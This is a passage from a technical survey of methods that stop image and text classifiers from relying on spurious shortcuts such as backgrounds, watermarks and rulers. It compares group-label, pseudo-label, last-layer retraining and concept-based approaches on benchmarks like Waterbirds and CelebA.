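| ERM on equal-sized groups | Background | +1.3 | −36.4 | −35.8 |
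| Last-layer retraining | Background | −9.8 | −13.6 | −58.9 |
| Group DRO | Object | −31.4 | −0.5 | −54.9 |
| Group DRO | Both | −10.9 | −3.6 | −16.4 |

With background labels, Group DRO made the network much less dependent on the background but more than doubled the loss of accuracy from a mismatched object. With object labels, the opposite happened. When the network can no longer gain from one cue, it can still easily be right 95% of the time by using the other.

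The one-label methods still improved on ERM when both cues were mismatched, so they were not worse overall. They did worse than ERM on images where only the unlabelled cue was mismatched, which are 19 times as common in the training data as images where both are. Someone who evaluated the model only on the labelled shortcut would see an improvement and miss this decline.

Labelling both shortcuts helps, but it creates small groups. When Li and colleagues cut all eight groups to the size of the smallest, every gap shrank to less than seven points. However, accuracy on data like the training data was 71.1%, compared with 97.6% for ERM.

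Methods that guess the groups from a model's mistakes have the same problem, because the network learns the two shortcuts at different times. After one pass through the training data, ERM's predictions matched the background in 82.6% of validation images and the object in 60.6%. After two passes, both figures were a little over 70%. When *Just Train Twice* collected mistakes after one pass, it reduced dependence on the background and increased dependence on the object. When it collected them after two passes, it did the opposite. Which shortcut remained therefore depended on the number of passes, a setting most users would choose by trial and error.

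Unrecorded shortcuts also occur in datasets that researchers have studied for years. Li and colleagues noticed that many photographs of cartons in ImageNet, a standard image collection, have a Chinese watermark across the middle. Adding a similar watermark to all the validation images lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy from 76.1% to 49.4%. No metadata field records the watermark, and the researchers found it by looking at which parts of the images the network used.

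### Searching for shortcuts in text

Text makes the search easier, because a program can check a sentence for many kinds of pattern. *UNMASK* (Ravuru and Srivastava, 2026) uses this to look for shortcuts that nobody has listed. It gives a large language model batches of training examples without class labels and asks for surface patterns that should not matter to the task. The model must write each pattern as an expression that is true or false for any text, such as whether the second sentence contains "never".

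A statistical filter then keeps the patterns whose association with a class holds in two separate parts of the data. A classifier may not use these patterns, so Ravuru and Srivastava also test it directly. One language model edits each text to remove the pattern while preserving the text's meaning, and another checks the result. If the edits significantly lower the classifier's probability for the associated class, the pattern counts as a shortcut that the classifier uses.

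On MultiNLI, the search returned ten patterns, including the well-known negation words and heavy word overlap between the two sentences. BERT used nine, while RoBERTa, a more extensively pretrained model, used six. Neither used the pattern with "always" or "every" in one sentence and "never" or "no" in the other, although it multiplied the odds of one class by ten. Someone choosing which patterns to label only by their correlation with the target would have included this one.

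The expressions can also label every training example automatically, and these labels can define groups for last-layer retraining. Ravuru and Srivastava tried this on CivilComments, a collection of online comments where mentions of some social groups are associated with toxicity. With BERT, worst-group accuracy rose from 59.0% to 71.8%, close to the 70.1% that Kirichenko and colleagues had reported with hand-made group labels. The two figures come from separate studies, so the difference is not evidence that automatic labels are better. Six of the ten patterns contained identity terms, and together they covered all of the benchmark's eight identities except "male" and "female".

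The better groups did not help every method. Ravuru and Srivastava also used a different debiasing method, which trains the classifier alongside a model that sees only the shortcuts. With this method, their patterns gave 66.0% worst-group accuracy, compared with 69.3% for a list of the words most associated with toxicity.

Lin and colleagues' theorem still applies to this search, since the training data consist only of texts and class labels. The missing information comes from the language models, which judge which patterns are irrelevant to the task and which edits preserve the meaning. If the models make the same mistake about the task, the statistical tests will not reveal it. A person checked 100 of the accepted edits and found that 94 had kept the correct label.

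The search also covers only patterns that someone could write as a short expression. A classifier that relies on a comment's topic or general style could pass every check, because no such expression captures those features.

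## Labelling the shortcut on a small part of the data

Someone who knows the shortcut, but whose data doesn't record it, can label it on a few hundred examples and leave the rest with class labels only. In 2022, researchers proposed three ways to use these labels: predict the missing shortcut labels and train on the predictions, train against the worst shortcut labels the remaining examples could have, or refit only the network's last layer on the examples with shortcut labels. The results depend heavily on which examples people label.

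### What a random sample contains

Labelling the background in a random 10% of the Waterbirds training set means marking about 480 images. On average, between five and six of them (1.2%) will be waterbirds on land, and about one random sample in 14 will contain two or fewer. If the annotator sets half the labels aside for validation, about three of these birds are left for training.

Class labels shorten the search, because an annotator who wants waterbirds on land can skip the landbirds. One waterbird in 20 is on land, so finding ten means checking about 200 photographs, compared with about 860 when drawing from the whole training set. The annotator has to look at all 200, so the number of photographs checked is a better measure of the work than the number of labels used in training.

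### Predicting the missing labels

Sohoni, Sanjabi and colleagues (2022), in *BARACK*, train two networks in turn.

1. The first network learns to predict the group from the labelled images. It receives the class label as well as the image, so for a waterbird it only has to choose between land and water. It trains with the Group DRO loss, so that rare groups count, and a second labelled set of the same size decides which version to keep.
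2. This network assigns a group to every unlabelled training image. A label that a model has guessed in this way is a pseudo-label.
3. The second network learns the actual task with Group DRO, using true group labels where they exist and pseudo-labels elsewhere.

Leaving out the class label in the first step lowered the final worst-group accuracy on every dataset, often by ten points or more.

The table compares BARACK with Group DRO trained on the labelled images alone. The figures are worst-group accuracies.

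| Labelled training images per group | Waterbirds, labelled images only | Waterbirds, BARACK | CelebA, labelled images only | CelebA, BARACK |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 76.4% | 83.0% | 56.9% | 81.1% |
| 16 | 83.9% | 86.9% | 75.5% | 83.0% |
| 32 | 86.9% | 89.6% | 76.6% | 83.8% |
| 64 | – | – | 79.0% | 84.3% |

With all group labels, Group DRO reached 90.9% on Waterbirds and 89.3% on CelebA, while ERM reached 60.6% and 39.7%. On CelebA, eight labels per group gave most of the improvement over ERM, and increasing this to 64 added only three points.

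Sohoni and colleagues drew equal numbers of images from each group, which is possible only if the groups are already known. At 32 images per group, BARACK trains on 128 labels, or 2.7% of the Waterbirds training set. But 32 is 57% of the training set's waterbirds on land, and an annotator would have to go through roughly 640 waterbirds to find that many. Sohoni and colleagues point out that a random sample can be cut down to a balanced one, but a random 10% of Waterbirds would then leave five or six images per group, fewer than in any setting they tested.

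Both networks also start from a ResNet-50 pretrained on a large set of labelled photographs. When the starting network was pretrained without labels, BARACK's result on Waterbirds at 32 labels per group fell to 73.3%, or 83.0% with randomly altered copies of the training images. Group DRO with all the labels also fell, to 79.6% and 85.1% respectively.

### What BARACK's bound guarantees

Let $m$ be the number of examples with group labels, $n$ the number of training examples in total, and $q$ the smallest group's share of the data. The smallest group then has about $qm$ labelled examples. Write $L(f)$ for the worst-group loss of the final classifier and $L^{*}$ for the lowest worst-group loss possible. If the group predictor's error rate is at most $r$ in every group, Sohoni and colleagues prove that with high probability

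$$L(f)\le L^{*}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{r}{q}+\frac{1}{\sqrt{qn}}\right),$$

where $\tilde O$ hides constants and logarithms. Suppose also that a perfect group predictor exists. Standard learning theory then gives an error rate of order $1/\sqrt{qm}$ in the smallest group and lower rates in the larger ones, which leads to

$$L(f)\le L^{*}+\tilde O\!\left(\frac{1}{q\sqrt m}\right).$$

For a given $q$, the excess loss is inversely proportional to the square root of the number of labelled examples in the smallest group, so halving the excess loss takes four times as many labelled examples in that group.

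Group DRO trained on the labelled examples alone has a bound of $\tilde O(1/\sqrt{qm})$. Sohoni and colleagues' bound is larger by a factor of $1/\sqrt q$, about nine for Waterbirds, though they call it slightly weaker. The bounds therefore don't justify using the unlabelled examples, although BARACK did better in every experiment than Group DRO trained on the labelled examples alone.

The bound improves if the group predictor also learns from the unlabelled images. Under further technical conditions, including that $m$ is at least of order $\sqrt n$, the excess loss is $\tilde O(1/(q\sqrt n)+1/(qm))$, so the term that depends on labels shrinks as $1/m$ instead of $1/\sqrt m$. Sohoni and colleagues tested this by training a classifier to distinguish vehicles from animals, with few aeroplanes in the training data. With eight labels per group, the group predictor's accuracy in its worst group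 rose from 42.9% to 83.7%, and the final classifier's worst-group accuracy rose from 90.4% to 94.0%.

Comparing BARACK with ERM requires the further assumption that, within each true group, a classifier's loss on the bird task is independent of the predicted group. BARACK's bound is then the smaller of the bound above and ERM's upper bound, which is the worst-group loss of the model with the lowest average loss, plus $\tilde O(1/\sqrt{qn})$. BARACK's bound is therefore no worse than ERM's, but it is better only if there are enough labels to make the bound above the smaller of the two.

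ERM's worst-group loss can be much higher than the lowest possible. Suppose the input contains no information about the class, and one of two classes makes up 1% of the data. ERM gives that class a probability of 1%, so its loss on the rare class is $\ln 100\approx4.6$. Predicting 50% for each class would give a loss of 0.69 on both.

The independence assumption is unlikely to hold exactly. A group predictor probably makes most of its mistakes on ambiguous scenes such as lake shores, where the background also misleads the bird classifier less. To see how much this matters, Sohoni and colleagues randomly flipped some of the true group labels until the error rates matched those of their predictor. Group DRO trained on the flipped labels did about as well as BARACK in most settings. The exception was a digit task with very few 8s, where BARACK did worse than group DRO trained on the flipped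 labels when few examples had group labels.

### How wrong pseudo-labels enter the robust loss

The term $r/q$ comes from the difference in size between groups. Suppose the predictor is wrong about 5% of the images in each Waterbirds group. It assigns 53 of the 56 waterbirds on land to the right group, but it also assigns 53 of the 1,057 waterbirds on water to that group, so half of the images in the predicted group don't belong there. If the classifier's loss is 2.0 on waterbirds on land and 0.1 on waterbirds on water, Group DRO computes a loss of 1.05 for the predicted group. The three missed birds end up in a group of about a thousand, where their losses barely change the average.

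With 32 labels per group, BARACK's predictor labelled 93.1% of Waterbirds images correctly on average. At that rate, most of the images it labelled "waterbirds on land" would actually show waterbirds on water, yet the final classifier was only 1.3 points behind Group DRO with true labels. This is probably because the group still has the highest loss of the four even when diluted with mislabelled images, so Group DRO gives it the most weight.

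In *Spread Spurious Attribute*, Nam, Kim and colleagues (2022) try to make the predictor itself less biased. They have shortcut labels for the validation images but not the training images.

1. They split the labelled images in two, training the predictor on one part and checking it on the other.
2. The predictor also trains on part of the unlabelled images, with its own predictions as labels, but only where its confidence exceeds a threshold. It then labels the unlabelled images it has not trained on, and the procedure is repeated until every training image has a pseudo-label.
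3. A new network trains with Group DRO on the pseudo-labelled images, and the labelled images serve for tuning.

A single confidence threshold favours the large groups, because the predictor becomes confident about them sooner. In one CelebA experiment, the predictor had 494 labelled photographs to learn from, including four of blond men. A single threshold admitted 45,897 photographs of women who were not blond but only 712 of blond men. Nam and colleagues instead fix the threshold for the smallest group and raise the others until every group contributes about equally. This admitted 501 to 716 photographs from each group.

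The table shows how often the predictor identified the person's sex correctly in that experiment.

| Predictor trained on | Non-blond women | Non-blond men | Blond women | Blond men |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled photographs only | 88.0% | 89.7% | 96.3% | 68.7% |
| Unlabelled ones too, one threshold | 92.2% | 94.2% | 98.4% | 67.8% |
| Unlabelled ones too, a threshold per group | 83.3% | 90.6% | 92.7% | 75.7% |

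Using separate thresholds identifies more of the blond men but also misclassifies more of the blond women as men, and there are 16 times as many blond women. If these rates held across the training set, the predicted group of blond men would contain about 1,050 men and 1,670 women, compared with about 940 men and 370 women using one threshold.

The thresholds only determine which images train the predictor. In the last step, every training image gets a pseudo-label, however low the predictor's confidence. Group DRO uses all of these labels, so low-confidence mistakes still enter the robust loss.

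Worst-group accuracy hardly changed as Nam and colleagues reduced the share of validation labels they used.

| Share of validation labels | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 89.0% | 89.8% |
| 20% | 88.9% | 88.9% |
| 10% | 88.9% | 90.0% |
| 5% | 87.1% | 86.7% |
| Group DRO with all training and validation labels | 89.2% | 88.5% |

Five per cent of the CelebA validation set is 993 photographs. On the text datasets MultiNLI and CivilComments, using 5% of the validation labels also gave about the same worst-group accuracy as Group DRO with all of them.

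The Waterbirds result benefits from taking the labelled images from the validation set, which is much more balanced than the training set. At the 10% setting, the predictor trained on 58 labelled images, six of which showed waterbirds on land. A random sample of 58 training images would contain no waterbirds on land about half the time.

### Training against the worst possible labels

Predicting a missing label is not always acceptable. If the shortcut is sex or race, some people may have declined to state it, and a pseudo-label is a guess at what they withheld. Lokhande, Sohn and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Group Robustness in the presence of Partial Group Labels*, therefore avoid settling on one label per person. Their method, worst-off DRO, considers every assignment of examples to groups that fits the known facts, and trains against the worst of them:

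$$\min_f\;\max_{a}\;\max_{\hat g\in\mathcal C}\;\sum_j a_j\,\hat R_j(f,\hat g).$$

Here $\hat g$ is an assignment, $\hat R_j$ is the average loss of group $j$ under that assignment, and $a_j$ is the group's weight. The set $\mathcal C$ contains the assignments that agree with all the known labels and give each group roughly its estimated share of the data.

If the true assignment is in $\mathcal C$, this objective is at least as large as that of Group DRO with full labels, so minimising it pushes down an upper bound on the loss that matters. With $K$ labelled examples out of $N$, and group shares allowed to differ from their estimates by $\epsilon+\delta$, Lokhande and colleagues show that the true assignment is in $\mathcal C$ with probability at least

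$$1-2e^{-2N\epsilon^2}-2e^{-2K\delta^2}.$$

This guarantee requires labels to be missing completely at random, which may well be false when people withhold their sex or race. It is also weak for rare groups. With 508 labels and $\delta=0.05$, the last term is 0.16, but this tolerance of five percentage points is four times the share of waterbirds on land. With $\delta=0.01$, the last term is larger than one, so the formula gives no guarantee. Estimates of a rare group's share are usually more accurate than this general formula implies, but they are still rough with five labelled examples from the group.

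To make the problem solvable, Lokhande and colleagues let an example belong partly to several groups. They repeatedly find the worst assignment, update the network and raise the weights of groups with high loss. The worst assignment puts the unlabelled examples with the highest losses into groups with a large weight and a small share of the data. Their constraints don't require an assignment to agree with the known class, so a landbird with a high loss could count as a waterbird on land. BARACK prevents this by giving the group predictor the class.

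The method was tested in 2022 with shortcut labels on about 10% of the training data, or 5% for CelebA. The digits are coloured, and the Adult task is to predict income from census records. The last four columns of the table give accuracy on the minority group.

| Dataset | Labelled examples | From the minority group | ERM | Group DRO, labelled only | Worst-off DRO | Group DRO, all labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
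| Waterbirds | 508 | 5 | 60% | 44% | 65% | 83% |
| Digits | 3,983 | 276 | 13% | 36% | 39% | 50% |
| Adult | 1,308 | 63 | 68% | 67% | 71% | 82% |
| CelebA | 8,030 | 62 | 45% | 40% | 49% | 80% |

On the datasets other than the digits, worst-off DRO scored three to five points higher than ERM but far below Group DRO with all the labels. On Waterbirds, a method that uses no group labels and concentrates on high-loss examples also reached 65%.

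More labels improved worst-off DRO only up to a point, which differed between datasets, while Group DRO trained on the labelled examples alone kept improving until it matched the result with full labels. Avoiding pseudo-labels seems to reduce accuracy a good deal, and the main reason to accept the loss is privacy.

### Retraining only the last layer

Kirichenko and colleagues refit the last layer of an ERM network on labelled examples that the network has not seen, without trying to recover the missing labels. In this method, called deep feature reweighting, they keep every example from the smallest group, cut the other groups to the same size, and fit a logistic regression to the network's representations. They repeat this ten times with different random subsets and average the weights. Because the balanced set is small compared with the number of features, they add a penalty that sets many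 of the weights to zero. The penalty's strength is the only setting to tune.

This can only work if the representation already contains the intended feature. Kirichenko and colleagues tested this with pictures of a digit above a garment. The garment determined the class, and in training the digit always matched it. The network relied entirely on the digit, and its worst-group accuracy was zero, but a logistic regression on its representation could still identify the garment with high accuracy. They also replaced the garments with cars and trucks, which are much harder to learn than the digits. The regression then no longer worked well when the digit always matched the class in training, but it did when 1% of the training pictures were mismatched.

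On the standard benchmarks, deep feature reweighting had about the same worst-group accuracy as Spread Spurious Attribute when both used the same validation labels.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | MultiNLI | CivilComments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 74.9% | 46.9% | 65.9% | 55.6% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 92.9% | 88.3% | 74.7% | 70.1% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | 89.0% | 89.8% | 76.6% | 69.9% |
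| Group DRO, all training labels | 91.4% | 88.9% | 77.7% | 69.9% |

Retraining the last layer can change how much weight a shortcut gets, but it leaves the rest of the network unchanged. ImageNet classifiers tend to recognise objects by texture when texture and shape conflict, and a standard ResNet-50 used shape in only 21.4% of such cases. Refitting its last layer on images without informative texture raised this to 34.0%, while training the whole network on those images raised it to 81.4%. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023) examined last-layer retraining on medical data in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?* and concluded that it can improve worst-group accuracy but leaves the model susceptible to shortcuts.

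Later work reduced the labels further. *Towards Last-layer Retraining for Group Robustness with Fewer Annotations* (2023) reports that refitting the last layer on held-out data with equal numbers from each class is a strong baseline that needs no shortcut labels. The paper also proposes adjusting the last layer on held-out examples where the trained network and an earlier version of it disagree. This method performed nearly as well as deep feature reweighting, but it needed no group labels and used class labels for less than 3% of the held-out data. The paper leaves open why refitting on a held-out part of the training data helps at all.

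### Ten chosen images per group

The predictors of 2022 had to learn what a water background looks like from a few dozen labelled images. Vision-language models, trained on images paired with text, now provide representations that distinguish many such attributes. *SpurCon* (Nadir, Levi and colleagues, 2026) uses the image encoders of two of these models, CLIP for photographs of birds and BiomedCLIP for medical images. The expert shows the model examples of the shortcut and doesn't have to describe it in words.

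For a task with two classes and two shortcut values, an expert picks ten images from each of the four groups, 40 in all. The method averages the representations of the 20 images with water backgrounds into one prototype and those of the 20 with land backgrounds into another. Each prototype covers both classes equally, so the difference between them should reflect the background more than the bird. Every other image gets the background label of the more similar prototype, so there is no need to train a predictor. On Waterbirds, accuracy barely improved with more than ten images per group.

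SpurCon then trains a small network on top of the fixed representations to pull images of the same class together. The pull is strongest when the images also share an identifier, such as the patient, but differ in the predicted shortcut. On Waterbirds the identifier is the bird's species, which the other methods do not use.

One medical task is detecting a collapsed lung in CheXpert X-rays, where the shortcut is a support device such as a chest tube. The other is detecting malignant skin lesions, where the shortcut is a ruler in the picture. The figures are worst-group accuracies. The first two rows are logistic regressions on the same fixed representations.

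| Method | Waterbirds | Chest X-rays | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shortcut labels | 58.1% | 35.6% | 0.0% |
| Groups weighted by predicted labels | 79.4% | 71.0% | 58.6% |
| SpurCon | 87.1% | 73.0% | 65.0% |
| Deep feature reweighting | 82.2% | 58.6% | 26.9% |

On the medical images, most of the gain came from weighting the examples by their predicted groups. Deep feature reweighting did much worse there. This fits the conclusion of Le and colleagues, although Nadir and colleagues used predicted labels and a different network.

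The predicted labels had an AUROC of 97.3% for devices in the X-rays, 95.4% for bird backgrounds and 80.9% for rulers. Even so, the group sizes that Nadir and colleagues list show that the labels put many X-rays in the wrong group. The training and validation X-rays include 690 scans of a collapsed lung without a device, but the predictions put only 307 scans in that group, so they missed more than half of it. They also put 344 scans in the group of healthy scans with a device, which should contain only 221.

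Nadir and colleagues also corrupted labels on the skin images. Worst-group accuracy was 64.0% when 10% of the expert's labels were wrong and 60.8% when 10% of the predicted labels were wrong. A few images with swapped labels move the two prototypes closer together but barely change which one a new image is closer to, whereas a wrong predicted label is used directly in training. With 20% of the expert's labels wrong, accuracy was 58.9%, about the same as the weighted logistic regression achieved with the original labels.

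### Which examples to label

The table collects the Waterbirds results. BARACK and Spread Spurious Attribute used about as many labels again for validation.

| Method | How the images were chosen | Labelled images | Waterbirds on land among them | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, labelled only (Lokhande and colleagues) | At random | 508 | 5 | 44% |
| Worst-off DRO | At random | 508 | 5 | 65% |
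| Group DRO, labelled only (Sohoni and colleagues) | Equally from each group | 32 | 8 | 76.4% |
| BARACK | Equally from each group | 32 | 8 | 83.0% |
| BARACK | Equally from each group | 128 | 32 | 89.6% |
| Spread Spurious Attribute | From the more balanced validation set | 58 | 6 | 88.9% |
| SpurCon | By an expert, ten per group | 40 | 10 | 87.1% |
| Deep feature reweighting | The whole validation set | About 1,200 | About 130 | 92.9% |

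The studies trained and tuned their models differently, so small gaps between rows mean little. But Group DRO trained only on labelled images did far better with 32 balanced images than with 508 random ones.

The number of minority examples does not fully explain this. On CelebA, Lokhande and colleagues reached 40% by training Group DRO on 8,030 photographs, which included 62 labelled blond men. Sohoni and colleagues reached 79.0% with 256 photographs, which included 64 blond men. Sohoni and colleagues sampled equally from the groups during training and chose models by worst-group accuracy, while Lokhande and colleagues drew their batches at random and shortlisted models by average accuracy. Balancing a random labelled sample before training can therefore probably help a lot, without any more labelling.

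Collecting balanced labels can require a long search, even for an expert. In the X-ray data, about 4% of the scans with a collapsed lung show no device, and 1.3% of the healthy scans show one. Finding ten of each requires looking through roughly 1,000 scans, unless the hospital has recorded the devices, as in CheXpert.

An annotator could shorten the search by first inspecting images that an ordinary model misclassifies, or images where early and late versions of the model disagree. The resulting sample isn't random, which matters for some methods. Worst-off DRO would overestimate the share of the rare groups unless the shares come from another source. BARACK's analysis allows the labelled set to have different group proportions, but it requires the images within each group to be typical of that group. Waterbirds on land that a model misclassifies are likely to be harder than typical ones.

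## Training with concept labels and sets of concept examples

SpurCon and BARACK need only a few dozen shortcut labels, but those labels must be on photographs of birds. To train a bird classifier to ignore water, someone could instead collect pictures of water without birds. A network trained on birds can process these pictures, and its internal response indicates how it represents water.

### Concept activation vectors

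A network can represent any image as a list of numbers, even an image unrelated to its task. To fit a concept activation vector for water, we pass images with and without water through the network and train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of representations. The concept activation vector $v$ is perpendicular to the classifier's boundary and points towards the water side. For an image $x$ with representation $g(x)$, a larger value of $v\cdot g(x)$ means that the representation is more like those of the water images. Been Kim and others introduced the technique in 2018 to interpret networks.

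This procedure does not use the bird photographs or their labels, so the amount of labelling it needs depends on the number of concepts and not on the size of the training set. *Discover and Cure* (Wu, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2023) fits each vector on 150 images with the concept and 150 without it. Ten concepts therefore need at most 3,000 images, whether the training set has five thousand photographs or five million. Marking all 224 of the paper's concepts on every Waterbirds training image would take more than a million judgements.

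The vector is specific to one network, so it must be refitted whenever the network changes, although this takes only computing time. More seriously, the vector captures whatever separates the two sets of pictures. If the water scenes are mostly blue and the others are not, it may represent the color blue instead of water. Concept sets can therefore contain their own shortcuts. For example, Wu and colleagues noticed that the tree photographs in an existing concept collection often included people, such as hikers.

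### Discover and Cure

Wu and colleagues use concept activation vectors to find which concepts a classifier uses as shortcuts, then change the training images to make those concepts less useful. They begin with a concept bank of 224 concepts, such as "bamboo", "striped" and "sofa", with 200 pictures of each. Stable Diffusion, an image generator, makes the pictures from the concepts' names, so adding a concept requires only its name.

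The method, DISC, then has three steps, and repeats the second and third throughout training.

1. It trains an ERM network and clusters the images of each class by their representations and predictions. Cats photographed indoors might form one cluster and cats outdoors another. One cluster from each class, combined at random, makes an environment.
2. For each environment, it computes how a training step on that environment alone would change the weights of the network's last layer. The concept's pull on a class is how far this step would move the weights for that class along the concept's vector. The concept's sensitivity is the variance of its pull across environments, measured for the class on which its total pull is largest.
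3. It blends pictures of the most sensitive concepts into training images from the other classes, which keep their labels. If "bed" is a sensitive concept for cats, some dog photographs get a bed blended into them.

Suppose the influence of "bed" on the class "cat" is 0.9 in one environment and 0.1 in another, while the influence of a cat's ears is 0.5 in both. The sensitivity is then 0.16 for "bed" and zero for the ears. The blended image is $x'=\lambda x+(1-\lambda)x_c$, where $x$ is the training image, $x_c$ is the concept picture and $\lambda$ is a random number with a mean of one half.

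Wu and colleagues tested DISC on four datasets. In MetaShift, the training cats appear with sofas or beds and the dogs with benches or bikes, but both appear with shelves at test time. The satellite task is to classify land use in different parts of the world. The skin-lesion task has seven shortcuts, including rulers and ink marks, whose associations with the diagnosis reverse at test time. The table gives AUROC for the skin lesions and worst-group accuracy for the other three datasets, as percentages.

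| Method | MetaShift | Waterbirds | Satellite images | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 62.1 | 63.7 | 32.3 | 36.4 |
| ERM with ordinary image alterations | 65.7 | 76.4 | 35.7 | 38.9 |
| *Just Train Twice* | 64.6 | 86.7 | 33.4 | 33.8 |
| Group DRO | 66.0 | 90.6 | 30.8 | 36.4 |
| DISC | 73.5 | 88.7 | 36.1 | 55.1 |

On Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues also gave the minority groups extra weight, which requires knowing the groups, so the result doesn't show that concept sets can replace group labels. That weighting alone reached 76.2%. On the other datasets, DISC trained without group labels. Its gain on MetaShift is large, but on the satellite images it is only 0.4 points ahead of ordinary image alterations. On the skin lesions, its AUROC of 55.1% is much higher than the other methods' but barely above guessing.

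Versions of DISC with one part changed show where the improvement comes from.

| Version | MetaShift | Waterbirds | Skin lesions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concept pictures chosen at random | 64.5 | 85.9 | 49.3 |
| Sensitivities computed once, before training | 68.3 | 86.5 | 47.1 |
| Examples reweighted instead of blended | 62.5 | 81.4 | 35.9 |
| Full method | 72.6 | 88.7 | 55.1 |

Finding the right concepts accounted for most of the gain on MetaShift but mattered little on Waterbirds, where blending in random concept pictures came within three points of the full method. On the skin lesions, computing the sensitivities only once did worse than choosing concepts at random. Wu and colleagues found that removing the concepts the network was most sensitive to at the start could make it rely more on others, the same problem Li and colleagues found with UrbanCars.

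The bank does not need to contain the exact shortcut. It has no concept for rulers, but "stripes" was among the three most sensitive concepts for the skin lesions, probably because ruler markings look like stripes. When Wu and colleagues deleted "bamboo" and "forest" from the bank for Waterbirds, "canopy", "ground" and "plant" took their place, and worst-group accuracy fell by only 0.9 points.

DISC needs the shortcut to be present in some images of the class and absent from others, which is a form of the overlap condition. If every cat in the training set were on a bed, the influence of "bed" would be as steady as that of the ears, and DISC could not distinguish the two. Wu and colleagues prove that DISC has a lower test error than ERM in a simplified model, but the proof assumes that no shortcut concept appears in more than one class. Waterbirds violates this assumption, since some landbirds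 are on water.

A varying pull is also imperfect evidence of a shortcut. Webbed feet are visible in some photographs of waterbirds and hidden in others, so their pull could vary as much as that of the background. Lin and colleagues proved that it is impossible to determine which of the two to keep from the images and class labels alone. DISC gets part of the missing information from the user, who chooses which categories of concept to consider. For Waterbirds, Wu and colleagues allowed colours, textures and natural scenery, so "beak" was never a candidate.

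### Predicting the label from named concepts

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues introduced the concept bottleneck model in 2020. In this design, one network predicts a list of named concepts from the image, such as "black wings" and "cone-shaped bill", and a second, usually simple, model predicts the class from those concepts alone. If the list contains only features of birds, the second model has no input for the background. A developer can therefore exclude a shortcut by leaving it off the list, without labeling the background of any image.

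The original version needs a label for every concept on every training image. For the 112 bird attributes that researchers have used with Waterbirds, this means about 537,000 labels, compared with 4,795 for the background. The bird photographs came with attribute labels, but most datasets have none, and labelling the shortcut in those would take far less work.

Pretrained models can provide the concepts instead. CLIP, the vision-language model that SpurCon uses for birds, scores how well an image matches a phrase such as "black wings". LLaVA, a language model that accepts images, can answer a yes-or-no question about each concept. In *Constructing Concept-based Models to Mitigate Spurious Correlations with Minimal Human Effort*, Kim, Wang and Qiu (2024) compared the two approaches on Waterbirds. They trained the LLaVA-based model's concept network on LLaVA's answers, while the CLIP-based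 models used CLIP's scores directly.

| Source of the concept values | Concepts | Worst-group accuracy | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | 112 bird attributes | 31.6% | 91.7% |
| LLaVA | 112 bird attributes | 80.8% | 83.8% |
| Human annotators | 112 bird attributes | 85.0% | 98.4% |
| CLIP | 370 bird attributes | 55.0% | 82.8% |
| LLaVA | 370 bird attributes | 80.5% | 94.1% |
| LLaVA | A list proposed by GPT-3 | 83.2% | 94.2% |

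In the same experiments, ERM reached 72.6% worst-group accuracy and Group DRO reached 91.4%. The LLaVA-based models therefore gained about 8 to 11 points over ERM without anyone labelling the backgrounds of the training images. However, Kim and colleagues used worst-group accuracy on the validation set to decide when to stop training, so they still needed group labels for that set.

When LLaVA said that a bird had an attribute, the human annotation agreed only 21% of the time on average. The bottleneck still worked fairly well, perhaps because many of these false positives were unrelated to the background, so they added noise without necessarily adding a shortcut.

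### Shortcuts that pass through the concepts

Both CLIP-based models had lower worst-group accuracy than ERM, even though none of their concepts described a background. A bottleneck removes a shortcut only if each concept score depends on what the concept's name describes. In Waterbirds, most birds with webbed feet are on water, so a network that learns to detect webbed feet can use the water, as an ordinary bird classifier can. If it does, the webbed-feet score passes information about the background to the second model.

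Kim and colleagues tested whether the concept scores contained information about the background by training another classifier to predict the background from them. With CLIP's scores for the 112 bird attributes, it was right 72.8% of the time, compared with 90.1% for a standard network's representation and 50% for guessing. With concepts learned from human annotation, accuracy was only 53.0%. These concepts may contain so little background information because many of the attributes differ between species within a class, where the background is of little help in predicting them.

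Kim and colleagues suggest two reasons for the leakage through CLIP. The captioned photographs used to train CLIP may have shown waterbirds mostly at sea. CLIP's scores are also continuous, so small differences between them can carry information that a yes-or-no value would discard. The comparison with human annotations does not distinguish between these explanations, because the annotations differ from CLIP's scores in both respects.

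LLaVA's answers can also rely on shortcuts. In a task with can openers and letter openers, it labeled 21% of the can openers as wooden, often because they were lying on a wooden table. Kim and colleagues used other models to cut the object out of the picture before querying LLaVA again, and the figure fell to 3%. Correcting the answers for "wood material" and "knife-like shape" this way raised worst-group accuracy from 80.0% to 90.0%. They first had to look through examples of LLaVA's mistakes to find out which answers needed correcting.

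Kazmierczak, Cohen and Clausel (2026), in *CHOQOLATE*, accept that CLIP's scores are entangled and group related concepts together. For instance, the score for a cat's tail rises on pictures that show only its face, because CLIP's scores for "tail", "muzzle" and "hair" are strongly correlated. Their model combines the concept scores $u_1,\dots,u_p$ into a few nodes, each of which computes

$$\sum_j a_j u_j+\sum_{j<l}\big(b_{jl}\min(u_j,u_l)+c_{jl}\max(u_j,u_l)\big).$$

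The weights are non-negative and sum to one. A second layer of the same kind turns the nodes into class scores. To remove a concept without retraining the model, Kazmierczak and colleagues set every weight that involves it to zero and scale up the rest so they sum to one again. If "lake" had 30% of a node's weight, including its pairs with other concepts, the other weights would each be divided by 0.7.

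For Waterbirds they used 48 concepts that describe birds and 9 that describe backgrounds. The table gives worst-group accuracy with standard deviations.

| Treatment of the shortcut concepts | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Kept | 46.5% ± 2.9 | 23.9% ± 2.7 |
| Left out before training | 60.3% ± 3.5 | 32.2% ± 1.5 |
| Removed after training | 68.3% ± 10.1 | 37.8% ± 12.0 |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 67.3% ± 9.5 | 47.2% ± 3.2 |

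Removing the concepts after training did about as well as leaving them out from the start, given how much the results vary. The model in the second row never received a score for any background concept, yet it still misclassified about 40% of the images in its worst group, which is further evidence of leakage. Group DRO also did much worse here than the roughly 90% it usually reaches on Waterbirds, so this comparison is weak evidence of how the method would fare against a well-trained network.

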